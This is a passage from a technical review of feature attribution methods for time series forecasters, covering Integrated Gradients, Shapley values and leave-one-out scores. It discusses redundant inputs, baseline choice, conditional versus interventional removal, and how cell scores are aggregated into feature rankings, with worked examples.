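The shortfall comes from squaring the error. If the payoff were the forecast itself, removing either copy would lower it by s/2, and the two leave-one-out scores would sum to s, the full change. With squared error, the shortfall grows with the number of copies. If the forecaster averages k copies, each has a leave-one-out score of (s/k)², and the scores sum to 1/k of the copies' joint value.

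Real inputs are rarely exact copies. Suppose the two inputs have correlation ρ, equal variance σ² and equal weights w, and the forecast errors are unrelated to the inputs. Replacing one input with its average raises the mean squared error by w²σ², and replacing both raises it by w²σ²(2 + 2ρ). The two leave-one-out scores therefore add up to 1/(1 + ρ) of the increase from replacing both, which is 51% when ρ is 0.98, 56% when it is 0.80 and 83% when it is 0.20.

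Squared error can also change the order of inputs to a linear forecaster. Let qᵢ be the amount by which input i moves the forecast, and Q the sum of these amounts. If the forecast is correct, the formulas of Zhao and colleagues give a Shapley value of qᵢQ and a leave-one-out score of qᵢ². IG applied to the squared error also gives qᵢQ.

For example, suppose three inputs move the forecast by +3, +1 and −2, for a total of +2. Their Shapley values are 6, 2 and −4, and their leave-one-out scores are 9, 1 and 4. The third input ranks last under Shapley values but second under leave-one-out. Removing it alone makes the forecast worse because it offsets part of the first input's effect. But when it is added first, it moves the forecast away from the outcome, so its average contribution is negative.

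When an input is copied, IG and Shapley values preserve its total credit but divide it among the copies, so the ranking depends on how many there are. Suppose an input moves the forecast by 1.0 and temperature moves it by 0.3. If the model averages three copies of that input, each scores 0.33 and they take the top three places. With four copies, each scores 0.25 and temperature ranks first.

Axiotis and colleagues identify the first of these effects, in which copies fill the top ranks and push out other useful inputs. Their proof uses a model that takes the maximum of the copies, where IG is undefined, as explained earlier. Averaging the copies instead keeps IG defined and gives the same equal split.

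Their solution, Greedy PIG, selects the highest-scoring inputs, fixes them at their current values and runs IG again on the others. In the toy forecaster, it would select yesterday's load first. Last week's load would then score 0 because the cap has already been reached, and temperature would come second. Axiotis and colleagues designed the method for users who want a short list of inputs, and acknowledge that it does not suit those who want redundant inputs to have equal scores.

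### Testing the redundancy explanation with TempShap

Zhao and colleagues tested whether redundancy explains the difference between Shapley values and leave-one-out in trained forecasters. TempShap, their cell-level method, replaces each absent cell with its variable's average in the training data. It uses negative squared error as the payoff, so a positive score means that the cell reduced the error.

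They first created data with eight inputs. Two were equally noisy copies of the signal that drove the outcome, and the other six were noise. The table shows the share of the pair's joint value that each method gave to the pair, as a mean and standard deviation over ten random seeds. The last column comes from the formula 1/(1 + ρ).

| Correlation between copies | TempShap | Leave-one-out | Formula for leave-one-out |
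|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 104% ± 8 | 50% ± 3 | 51% |
| 0.80 | 109% ± 10 | 42% ± 8 | 56% |
| 0.20 | 72% ± 47 | 84% ± 32 | 83% |

At a correlation of 0.98, the results match the calculation for two copies almost exactly. At 0.80, leave-one-out gave the pair less than the formula predicts, perhaps because a trained network is not linear and its errors can be related to its inputs. Zhao and colleagues report that the methods were indistinguishable at 0.20, as the redundancy explanation predicts, but the results varied so much between seeds that the experiment could have missed a substantial difference.

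The result for Shapley values also depends on treating single cells as players. In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment with each variable's whole history as one player, which left only eight players and let them compute the Shapley values exactly. The two copies together received 347% of their joint value on average, and the split between them was uneven and varied from seed to seed.

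Completeness allows this because it fixes only the total for all the players, not the share of any two. Zhao and colleagues also note that removing the whole history of one copy while keeping the other creates a very unusual input. The 104% at the cell level is therefore not a general property of Shapley values under redundancy.

They then used real data on the climate in Jena, oil temperature and exchange rates. On each dataset they trained a small Transformer, DLinear and an LSTM, a network that reads the window one step at a time. Each model received 24 past steps and predicted the next 24. They trained every combination with three random seeds, for 27 runs in total.

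In each run, they ranked the cells on one set of test windows and deleted them in that order on another, replacing deleted cells with training averages. A ranking scored well if accuracy fell early. TempShap's ranking did better than leave-one-out in 26 of the 27 runs. It did better than PAX-TS, which scores cells by making local changes to them, in 24 runs. Sign tests gave p-values below 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, though these overstate the evidence if runs on the same dataset tend to give similar results.

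Much of the advantage came from the signs of the scores. When Zhao and colleagues averaged absolute values instead, the Shapley ranking beat leave-one-out in only 16 runs and PAX-TS in 14. The example with movements of +3, +1 and −2 shows why signs matter. With all three inputs removed, the squared error is 4. Deleting in the Shapley order removes +3 and then +1, which raises the squared error to 9 and then 16 because the input that lowers the forecast remains. Deleting in the leave-one-out order removes +3 and then −2, which raises the error to 9 and then reduces it to 1.

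The largest gaps fit this explanation. They appeared with DLinear on the Jena and exchange-rate data, where the remaining inputs made the forecasts worse than having no inputs. The methods nearly tied on the oil temperature data, where past oil temperature dominated. Averaging absolute scores, a common practice, would remove most of the advantage TempShap showed in this test.

The advantage also disappeared when Zhao and colleagues filled in deleted cells with estimates based on the remaining cells instead of training averages. TempShap's signed ranking then beat leave-one-out in only 11 of the 27 runs and beat PAX-TS in only 3, and the ranking by absolute Shapley values had the highest median score. Some of the estimates for the oil temperature data were worse than simple averages, but excluding that dataset did not restore the advantage. TempShap won only 5 of the remaining 18 comparisons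 with leave-one-out.

Zhao and colleagues say they cannot yet explain why the result depends on the replacement values, and that they have shown redundancy to be the cause only in the artificial data. The real-data results are compatible with redundancy, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, given the importance of signs and the reversal under different replacement values.

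## Baselines and unrealistic inputs in time series

All the scores so far for the toy forecaster, F(a, b, c) = min(1, 0.8a + 3.2b) + 0.3c, use a baseline of zero. Changing the baseline can change a ranking even when the model, the forecast and the method stay the same. The table shows the scores of a (load a week ago), b (yesterday's load) and c (temperature), in that order, when both loads have a higher baseline and temperature's baseline is still 0.

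| Baseline for both loads | IG | Shapley values | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2, 0.8, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.6, 0.3 | 0, 0.2, 0.3 |
| 0.125 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 | 0, 0, 0.3 |
| 0.25 | 0, 0, 0.3 | 0, 0, 0.3 | 0, 0, 0.3 |

With a baseline of 0.25, the load terms already sum to 1, so the forecast starts at the cap and raising either load has no effect. All three methods give both loads a score of zero and rank temperature first. The methods now agree, but a reader can't tell from the scores that the forecaster depends on recent load. At a baseline of 0.125, temperature has already moved from last to first under Shapley values, while IG still ranks yesterday's load first.

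Linear forecasters have the same problem because each input's score is its weight times its distance from the baseline, as Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff point out in *Carefully choose the baseline* (2022). Suppose a model predicts 0.6 × load + 15 × temperature, and today's values are 1,000 MW and 30°C:

| Baseline | Score for load (MW) | Score for temperature (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| No load, 0°C | 600 | 450 |
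| No load, 0°F | 600 | 717 |
| Average load (980 MW), average temperature (20°C) | 12 | 150 |

IG, leave-one-out and Shapley values give identical scores within each row because the model is linear. But someone who ran IG with the first baseline and Shapley values with the third would get opposite rankings, and might wrongly attribute the difference to the methods. Mamalakis and colleagues therefore advise using the same baseline for every method in a comparison.

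### Choosing a baseline

Each baseline turns the request to explain a forecast into a different question:

| Baseline | Question |
|---|---|
| Zero in the original units | Why does the forecast differ from the one for a week with no load at 0°C? |
| Training mean | Why does it differ from the forecast for a week in which every value is average? |
| Seasonal profile | Why does it differ from the forecast for a normal week at this time of year? |
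| Sampled histories | Why does it differ from the model's average forecast over these past weeks? |
| Previous forecast's inputs | Why has the forecast changed since the last run? |

Zero is the usual baseline for IG, according to *TIMING* (2025), which deals with time series classifiers. *Right on Time* (2024) also used zeros in its experiments, some of them on forecasting, and tried no other baseline because the results were satisfactory. In the original units, zero may be a state that never occurs. For example, *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* notes that the Lorenz-63 system never visits the all-zero state, and that its mean state may not be possible either.

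*Evaluation of Local Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* (2020) objects to replacing inputs with zeros because this treats a covariate as contributing nothing whenever its value is zero. The study tested two averages instead, one over the current window and one over the whole series, which can give very different scores. If load is 1,000 MW in every hour of the window but averages 800 MW over the series, replacing each hour with the window average changes nothing, so every hour scores zero. Using the series average lowers each hour by 200 MW, so the scores can reflect the window's high demand.

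A seasonal profile, such as the average for each hour of the day and month of the year, keeps the daily cycle. If the baseline for a load forecasting model is an annual average instead, cold weather might get credit for raising forecast demand on almost every winter day. With a seasonal profile, only unusual cold would get credit, which is probably more useful to a grid operator who already expects winter to be cold.

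Mamalakis and colleagues show how much the baseline can matter in a trained network. Their network receives a map of one year's temperatures, with 10,512 cells, and estimates the global mean temperature that results from outside influences such as greenhouse gases, without natural fluctuations. For a simulated map of 2022, it estimated 15.4°C. They explained this one estimate with four baselines:

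| Baseline | Output for baseline | Difference to explain | Regions with the largest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | About 0°C | 15.4°C | Between 55°S and 55°N, parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | 1.3°C | Land and mid-latitude oceans, including the Himalayas |
| 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | North Pacific and Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, North Pacific and Southern Ocean |

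The Himalayas score high when the baseline is 1850–1880 but not when it is zero. The choice of method mattered far less here. IG and Deep SHAP, a fast approximation to Shapley values, gave almost identical maps whenever they had the same baseline. Mamalakis and colleagues attribute this agreement to the simple network and the nearly linear task, so it may not hold for a more complicated forecaster.

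Using many sampled histories as baselines avoids relying on a single reference. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) defines a version in which a coalition's value is the model's average output over many randomly drawn baselines. Expected Gradients similarly averages IG over sampled baselines.

Averaging scores over several baselines is different from using the average baseline. Suppose the toy forecaster's past data consist of two equally common kinds of day, one with both loads at 0 and one with both at 0.5, and temperature is always 0. If the baseline is the average day, with both loads at 0.25, a and b each score zero. Averaging the scores over the two real kinds of day gives a and b 0.1 and 0.4 under IG, and 0.2 and 0.3 under Shapley values. The results differ because the cap makes the forecast for the average day 1.0, while the average of the two days' forecasts is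 0.5.

How the samples are drawn also matters. *What went wrong and when?* (2020) compares random values from a uniform distribution with values drawn from an input's own data. As with permutation, drawing whole past weeks rather than separate hours keeps the replaced hours consistent with one another, but not with the hours left unchanged.

### Using an earlier forecast as the baseline

Users usually want to know why a forecast changed from one run to the next. If the earlier run's inputs are the baseline, inputs that haven't changed score zero, however much the model relies on them. *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes* (2022) uses Shapley values in this way and also treats a change in the underlying mechanism as a possible cause. In one example, a person's reported earnings rose by about 34% between 1976 and 1982. The method attributed most of the rise to changes in the inputs,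 mainly weeks worked and work experience. Its results can be puzzling when the effects of changes in the mechanism and the inputs cancel, leaving no overall change to explain.

The same idea can be applied to whole forecasting systems, as in the earlier paper on bank stress tests and credit-loss forecasts. Between two runs, a bank may change its loan data, economic scenario, models, business assumptions and managers' manual adjustments. Each of these blocks is a player. For a coalition S, the bank takes the blocks in S from the second run and the others from the first, then produces a forecast from the mixture. The coalition's value is that forecast minus the first run's, so the Shapley values add up to the total change in the forecast between runs.

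Banks commonly use a simpler method, called a walk, which replaces the blocks one at a time in a fixed order. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites*, show how the order can reverse the ranking. A model predicts a price of $2 and sales of 16 units, for revenue of $32. The actual price is $1 and actual sales are 10 units, for revenue of $10. The walk replaces predicted values with actual ones:

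| Order | Price's share of the $22 gap | Volume's share |
|---|---|---|
| Price first | $16 | $6 |
| Volume first | $10 | $12 |
| Average of both (Shapley values) | $13 | $9 |

The interaction between the two errors is $1 × 6 = $6, and a walk assigns all of it to whichever component goes first. Mei and Lin recommend averaging over all orders, which gives $13 and $9 here. IG gives the same amounts because revenue is a product of two inputs.

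Exact Shapley values for five blocks need 2⁵ − 2 = 30 runs beyond the original two, compared with four for a single walk. When the inputs fall into groups, Owen values need fewer runs than exact Shapley values because only one group at a time can be partly replaced. For nine inputs in three groups of three, this cuts the extra runs from 510 to 78, but the scores then depend on how the inputs are grouped.

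Although IG takes less computation, it often doesn't suit a bank's forecasting system. The two runs being compared may contain different loans or use different model code, and there is no halfway point between two versions of a program. Banks also sort continuous inputs into bands. Suppose a model assigns a loss rate of 1% to loans of up to 80% of a property's value and 3% to larger loans. If a loan moves from 78% to 82%, its loss rate triples, but the derivative is zero on both sides of the threshold, so IG assigns the change an attribution of zero.

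Some mixtures of old and new inputs also can't be run. A new model may require data that the old loan file lacks, or managers may have approved an adjustment for only one scenario. The paper suggests treating blocks that can't be changed separately as a single player. It takes exact Shapley values as the benchmark when there are few blocks, and proposes combining them with gradients when some inputs are continuous. It compares the methods' rules, requirements and the computation they need, but not their scores on actual bank forecasts, so it doesn't show how often they would rank the blocks differently.

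### Histories that never occur

A load forecasting model will accept almost any combination of numbers, including load histories that could not occur. Suppose load in neighbouring hours has a correlation of 0.98, and load at both 5 p.m. and 6 p.m. is two standard deviations above average. Given the load at 5 p.m., the load at 6 p.m. would normally be within a few tenths of a standard deviation of its expected value. Replacing the 6 p.m. load with the average puts it nearly two standard deviations below that expected value, about ten times the usual variation.

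A trained network might treat this sudden drop as a power cut, or respond arbitrarily because its training data contained nothing similar. The leave-one-out score for 6 p.m. would then combine the effect of losing the real reading with the effect of adding a false one. Shapley values for single cells require even less realistic histories, in which about half the hours might have their actual values and the rest their averages.

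IG's straight-line path produces smoother histories, but they can also be unrealistic. With a flat average as the baseline, the halfway point is a day with half the usual rise and fall. With a real day as the baseline, both ends of the path are realistic, but the middle may not be. If demand peaked at 8 a.m. on one day and at 6 p.m. on the other, the halfway day has two smaller peaks. The methods may therefore disagree partly because the network is reacting to different kinds of unfamiliar input.

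Treating related inputs as a group removes some of these problems. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* suggests changing physically connected variables together when testing explanations. For example, replacing a whole week of load at once avoids a one-hour drop, but the new load may still be implausible given the unchanged temperatures.

### Three models with two lags

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) examines this problem in models small enough to analyse by hand. Each model predicts the next value of a series from two past values, the earlier x₁ and the later x₂:

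- f₁ = βx₂
- f₂ = βx₂ + γx₁
- f₃ = βx₂ + γ(x₂ − δx₁)

For f₁ and f₂, the data follow x₂ = δx₁ + noise, so the lags are correlated but not interchangeable. For f₃, x₂ is exactly δx₁, so the term in brackets is always zero on real data and f₃ gives the same forecasts as f₁.

The preprint proposes two conditions for attribution methods. Models that agree on all real data should get the same scores, and an input should score zero if it is independent of the forecast once the other inputs are known. By this standard, x₁ should score zero under f₁ and f₃ but not under f₂. These are the scores that 11 methods gave x₁:

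| Method | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| IG | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Temporal IG | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| FIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

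The first four methods use gradients. They all separate f₁ from f₂ correctly but give x₁ a non-zero score under f₃. The next four replace inputs without using the other inputs' values, and they also give x₁ a non-zero score under f₃. FIT and WinIT draw replacements from a model of what is plausible given the remaining inputs, and Dynamask uses values such as a moving average of the series. All three give x₁ a score of zero under f₃, but FIT and WinIT also miss its real effect under f₂.

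Dynamask is the only method that passes all three tests, and its score under f₂ is 0.01. TS-MULE fails on f₁ because of a score of the same size. Because these margins are so small, the table is better evidence about groups of methods than about individual methods.

The saliency scores are consistent with γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.5. With β = 1, the model simplifies to f₃ = 1.5x₂ − 0.25x₁. If x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, both f₁ and f₃ predict 1. With a baseline of zero, IG, leave-one-out and Shapley values all give 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂ under f₁, but −0.5 to x₁ and 1.5 to x₂ under f₃. If temperature separately contributed 0.3, then by absolute score x₁ would rank below temperature under f₁ and above it under f₃, although the two models make the same forecasts on all real data.

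A realistic path doesn't solve this problem. Every point on IG's line from (0, 0) to (2, 1) satisfies x₂ = 0.5x₁, as in the real data. But the partial derivative with respect to x₁ measures how the output changes when x₁ changes and x₂ does not, which never happens in that data.

The scores can also become arbitrarily large. With γ = 10, f₃ makes the same forecasts on real data, but its scores are −10 for x₁ and 11 for x₂. Every value of γ fits the training data equally well. In a real network, a weight like this would depend on the initial weights and on any penalty for large weights. Lags that are almost perfectly correlated cause a milder version of the problem.

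### Being true to the model or to the data

There is a good case for giving x₁ a score under f₃, since f₃ reads it. If a faulty meter recorded x₁ as 0 instead of 2, f₁ would still predict 1, but f₃ would predict 1.5. Someone deciding which sensors to protect would want an attribution method that distinguishes between these models. The preprint's first condition rules this out by requiring the same scores for both.

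Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right approach depends on what the user wants to explain. Shapley values based on interventional removal describe how the model responds, while those based on conditional removal also reflect relationships in the data. The value functions are:

- **Interventional:** v(S) is the average forecast when the inputs in S have today's values and the others vary independently of them.
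- **Conditional:** v(S) is the average forecast over cases in which the inputs in S have today's values.

Conditional removal gives f₁ and f₃ the same scores, but it can also give credit to an input the model doesn't use. Take f₁ = x₂ with x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1 and lags that average zero. Each lag determines the other, so the conditional value is 1 once either is present. Each lag contributes 1 if it is added first and 0 if it is added second, so both have a Shapley value of 0.5, even though f₁ doesn't use x₁.

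| Method | f₁ (x₁, x₂) | f₃ (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional Shapley values | 0, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| Conditional Shapley values | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Conditional leave-one-out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

This matters even when the lags are not exact copies. If both are standardised and normally distributed, and they have the same value today, x₁'s share of the credit under f₁ is half the correlation between them, or 49% at a correlation of 0.98 and 25% at 0.5.

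Leave-one-out with conditional removal gives both lags a score of zero, because each can be reconstructed from the other. The preprint's second condition has a similar problem. When the lags determine each other, x₂ is independent of the forecast once x₁ is known, so under that condition x₂ should also score zero. Neither lag would then get any credit for a forecast that f₁ computes entirely from x₂.

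The calculation also helps explain an inconsistency in the preprint. According to one of its theorems, both interventional and conditional Shapley values give x₁ a non-zero score under f₁. This is true of conditional values, but interventional values give zero to any input the model never uses, as KernelSHAP did in the experiment.

Chen and colleagues found the same effect in health data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, without body mass index. The interventional Shapley value for body mass index was zero, but the conditional value was not, because body mass index is correlated with the model's inputs. Chen and colleagues suggest that conditional values could help detect a model that indirectly relies on a sensitive characteristic, though simply checking correlations might also work.

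In a test on a model of loan defaults, each applicant's inputs were ranked by each approach and set to their averages one at a time. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much faster. The test was bound to favour that ranking to some extent, since setting an input to its average while keeping the others is itself interventional removal.

The other example used gene activity in leukaemia patients, with a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. For a sparse linear model, conditional Shapley values found more of the 40 genes than interventional values did, because such a model often selects one gene from a correlated group and ignores the rest. Interventional values gave similar results when applied to a different linear model, which spreads its weights across correlated genes. That model took seconds to train, whereas estimating the quantities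 needed for the conditional values took six hours.

A forecaster worried about a faulty meter needs interventional scores, while one deciding which measurements carry information about future demand may prefer conditional scores. Researchers still disagree about which should be the default. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend interventional removal for almost all purposes. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer conditional removal for risk management, because unrealistic inputs can lead to implausibly large scores for highly correlated inputs. The scores of −10 and 11 above are an extreme case. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) combines the two approaches by splitting each score into a part that comes from the model and a part that comes from dependencies between inputs. For x₁ under f₁,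 those parts would be 0 and 0.5.

Conditional removal also requires a good estimate of which values are plausible for the removed inputs, given the remaining ones. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) identifies this as the main disadvantage of conditional removal compared with interventional removal. For a week of hourly data, the estimate has to cover any combination of missing hours and variables, so it usually needs a second model, which has its own errors.

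SHAPformer learns to forecast with inputs missing, so it needs no separate model, but its scores still aren't interventional. To predict well without yesterday's load, it has to use what the remaining inputs indicate about that load, much as conditional removal does. If two days of load carry the same information, SHAPformer may divide the credit between them even if its forecast from all the inputs relies mainly on one. IG applied to the same network could rank those days very differently.

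## From scores per time step to a ranking of features

A user who wants to know whether temperature matters more than price needs one score for each. Integrated Gradients and cell-level Shapley values instead give each variable a score at every time step of the input window, for every forecast horizon. The user has to combine these scores, and different ways of combining them can produce different rankings.

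Even a small example can produce thousands of scores. In Nixtla's *Explainability for Deep Learning Forecasting Models*, a tutorial for the NeuralForecast software library, a network forecasts two monthly series of airline passengers 12 months ahead from the past 24 months. IG gives 109 scores for each series and each month ahead, or 2,616 in all. Each set of 109 has 48 scores for past passenger numbers (one for each value and one for each marker of whether the value is available), 24 for a covariate known only up to the present, 36 for a covariate known in advance, and one for a fixed label.

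The tutorial reduces these to four totals by taking the first series and the first month ahead, then adding up the signed scores for each kind of input. The totals account for the difference between the forecast of 412.8 and the baseline forecast of 396.1. The library can also explain the lower and upper bounds of a forecast range, but by default it explains only the median. An input that mainly widens the range could therefore get a low score.

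### Signed and absolute totals

Suppose a forecaster reads two days of temperatures and two days of prices, and one forecast has these scores:

| | Yesterday | The day before | Signed total | Absolute total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | +0.6 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Price | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Price ranks first by signed total, and temperature ranks first by absolute total.

In an additive model, the signed totals match the group ablation scores. Removing both temperatures lowers the forecast by 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, and removing both prices lowers it by 0.4. The absolute total for temperature, 1.1, doesn't match the effect of any removal, because it adds the sizes of two effects that offset each other.

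The absolute total can still be useful to someone worried about single faulty readings. Scores like these are typical of a forecaster that responds to changes in temperature. If both days were 10 degrees above the baseline, the model adds 0.06 per degree for yesterday and subtracts 0.05 per degree for the day before. If yesterday's reading alone fell back to its baseline value, the forecast would change by 0.6, more than if both prices were lost. Losing the whole temperature feed would change the forecast by only 0.1, so the signed total is the better guide for someone deciding whether to pay for temperature data.

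*An Explainable Failure Prediction Framework for Neural Networks in Radio Access Networks* (2026) leaves the choice to the user. Its score for a variable in one prediction is

ψ = Σₜ [(1 − α)φₜ + α|φₜ|],

where φₜ is the variable's score at time step t. Setting α to 0 gives the signed total, and setting it to 1 gives the absolute total.

### Averaging over many forecasts

Ranking features over a whole year also requires choosing whether to take absolute values before or after each sum. Suppose the scores above are the same on a Monday and a Sunday. The model also has a weekday indicator with two cells, each scoring +0.4 on Monday and −0.4 on Sunday.

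| When to take the absolute value | Temperature | Price | Weekday |
|---|---|---|---|
| For each cell | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| For each forecast, after adding its cells | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| After averaging the two forecasts | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |

A different variable ranks first in each row, although the scores for the cells are the same throughout.

*Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) averages over samples both before and after taking absolute values. Averaging first lowers the scores of inputs whose effect changes sign between samples, which the paper treats as uncertain. This reasoning is less convincing for forecasting. A weekday indicator that correctly raises Monday's forecast and lowers Sunday's still scores zero in the last row.

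Published forecasting studies also differ on this. Zhao and colleagues take the absolute value of every cell's score before averaging, as in the first row. In their SHAPformer study, Hertel and colleagues take the absolute value of each group's score in each forecast, add these up over all forecasts, and convert the results to percentages, which is closer to the second row. The two studies' importance figures would not be directly comparable even for the same model.

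The number of forecasts matters less once it is reasonably large. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, the four most important variables stayed the same after a few dozen windows, although their scores took longer to settle. A few dozen windows may still not be enough for an indicator such as public holidays, which affects few days.

Even when averaged over every possible real input, a variable's score can be zero although the model depends on that variable. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) construct a function of two inputs, where all real pairs of inputs lie on a ring. The function depends on both inputs, but the first has an interventional Shapley value of zero at every point on the ring. This happens because the calculation also runs the function on combinations outside the ring, where they chose its values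 so that the contributions cancel.

They prove that a small average does justify dropping an input if the scores are computed after shuffling each column of the data separately. But for hourly load, shuffling would create the kind of unrealistic histories described earlier. The ring function was designed to make a small average misleading, so it doesn't show how often this happens in trained forecasters.

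### Totals or averages over cells

Variables with more cells have more scores to add up. In Nixtla's example, the covariate known in advance has 36 cells and the fixed label has one. If each of the 36 cells scored 0.02 and the label scored 0.3, the covariate would rank first by total (0.72 against 0.3) and the label would rank first by average (0.3 against 0.02).

Totals are usually the better choice for signed scores because they preserve completeness. Averages also depend on the sampling rate. If a variable were recorded every half hour instead of every hour and each score split into two equal parts, its total would stay the same but its average would halve. Totals and averages give the same ranking when all variables have the same number of cells, as in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues.

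Another weakness of absolute totals is that they accumulate estimation error. Suppose an irrelevant variable has 168 cells, each with a true score of zero and an independent, normally distributed estimation error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The average absolute error is 0.008 per cell, so the variable's absolute total is about 1.3, which would rank it above a fixed label with a real effect of 0.3. The errors mostly cancel in the signed total, which has a standard deviation of 0.13.

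### One horizon or all of them

A ranking for the next hour may not hold for the next day. Zhao and colleagues measured how many forecast steps the ranking takes to settle. At each step, they ranked the variables by their absolute scores up to that point and compared this ranking with the one over all 24 steps. The table gives the first step from which Kendall's correlation stays at 0.9 or higher.

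| Data | LSTM | Transformer | DLinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jena climate | 16 | 17 | 2 |
| Oil temperature | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Exchange rates | 1 | 4 | 4 |

On the Jena data, a ranking based on the first few hours could differ noticeably from the full one for the LSTM and the Transformer, while the first two hours are enough for DLinear. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

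The measure probably understates how much individual horizons differ, because a cumulative ranking changes slowly and at step 24 matches the full ranking by definition. Adding scores over horizons also gives most weight to the horizons with the largest scores. In artificial data where every variable's effect shrank by the same proportion at each step, the ranking was stable from the first step even though the scores kept falling.

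Other studies report scores for a single horizon. SHAPformer predicts the next 168 hours, but Hertel and colleagues plot how each input's value affects its score only for the 24th hour. The model's forecasts a week ahead may depend on temperature or past load quite differently from these day-ahead forecasts.

Another option is to take the maximum over horizons. Suppose one input scores 0.9 for a single horizon and zero for the other 23, while a second scores 0.1 for all 24. The first ranks higher by maximum, but its average is only 0.04, so the second ranks higher by average. *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Predictions* (2021) compared the maximum and the average for combining an observation's scores across several later predictions of deaths in hospital data. The average did slightly better.

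### Adding up cells or scoring whole variables

Instead of adding up cell scores, a user can treat each variable's whole history as one player and calculate its Shapley value directly. The two approaches can give different rankings. Take the forecaster

F = p × t₁ × t₂ + 0.2p,

where p is price and t₁ and t₂ are two past temperatures. All inputs are 1 today and 0 at baseline, so the forecast is 1.2.

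| Method | Temperature | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Cell-level Shapley values, added up | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| IG, added up | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Leave-one-out for each cell, added up | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Shapley values for whole variables | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Ablation of whole variables | 1.0 | 1.2 |

Temperature ranks first in the three methods that add up cells, and price ranks first in the two that score whole variables.

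The product p × t₁ × t₂ is an interaction worth 1, which Shapley values divide equally among the players. If each cell is a player, temperature's two cells together get two thirds. If each whole variable is a player, temperature gets half, and no coalition includes one temperature without the other.

If an interaction involves only one cell from each of two variables, both approaches split it equally. With a fixed baseline, they can therefore disagree only when an interaction involves at least three cells. In the earlier experiment with copied inputs, the pair's credit more than tripled when whole variables were the players.

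Conditional removal can make the two approaches disagree even without interactions. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) prove in *groupShapley* that the approaches agree if the model is a sum of separate functions of each group and the groups are statistically independent. In their simulations with ten inputs in three or five groups, the gap between the approaches for a linear model grew as the correlation between groups increased.

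They also found a large gap for a model with nonlinear interactions between groups, even when the inputs were independent. This is puzzling because each interaction involved only two inputs, so both approaches should split it equally between them. They estimated the value of each coalition from 1,000 random draws, so sampling error may explain at least part of the gap.

Jullum and colleagues see no reason to add up individual Shapley values, since this takes longer and the totals are generally not Shapley values for the groups. But scoring the groups directly can't show when a variable matters. In one test, Zhao and colleagues made the outcome depend on two variables during different periods, centred on steps 9 and 17 of the window. A method that scored whole variables and cell-level Shapley values both ranked these two first, but only the Shapley values showed when they mattered, locating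 their effects around steps 9.4 and 16.4.

*ShaTS* (2025) lets users group cells by time step, by variable, or by sets of related variables before calculating Shapley values.

Whether single values or groups of values are treated as players may make little difference on some real data. Hertel and colleagues explained the same ordinary Transformer for German load with one method of each kind and got similar importance scores. Both gave more weight to the hour and the weekday than to past load.

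### Revealing groups in a fixed order

Scoring groups takes less computation if they are revealed one at a time in a fixed order, as in the banks' walk described earlier, but the scores then depend on that order. For the forecaster above, price gets 0.2 and temperature 1.0 if price is revealed first, while price gets 1.2 and temperature 0 if temperature is revealed first.

*Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (Gosiewska and Biecek, 2019) shows the same effect in a model trained to predict whether passengers survived the sinking of the Titanic. The model gives a two-year-old boy in second class a 96% probability of survival. Revealing his ticket class lowers the probability by 7 percentage points if it comes before his age, but raises it by 48 points if it comes after. The total change is the same in both cases. Gosiewska and Biecek recommend trying many random orders and showing the range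 of scores for each input.

The preprint *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (Kechyn, 2026) applies this method, with one fixed order, to a neural sales forecaster. The forecaster is based on WaveNet, a network whose layers look progressively further back in time. It covers 174,685 series from the grocery retailer Corporación Favorita, each recording sales of one item in one store. The model predicts the next 16 days of sales from 90 days of sales and promotions. Its error, a weighted measure on a logarithmic scale, was 0.6137 without promotion data and 0.6102 with it, about 0.6% lower.

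Kechyn first added up Shapley-based scores, estimated from gradients, within groups such as seasonal pattern, recent trend and promotion. For an item that was almost always on promotion, the promotion group could get a share close to zero. In the preprint, Kechyn attributes this to groups with very few cells and to positive and negative scores cancelling. He argues that the low share falsely suggests the model ignores promotions.

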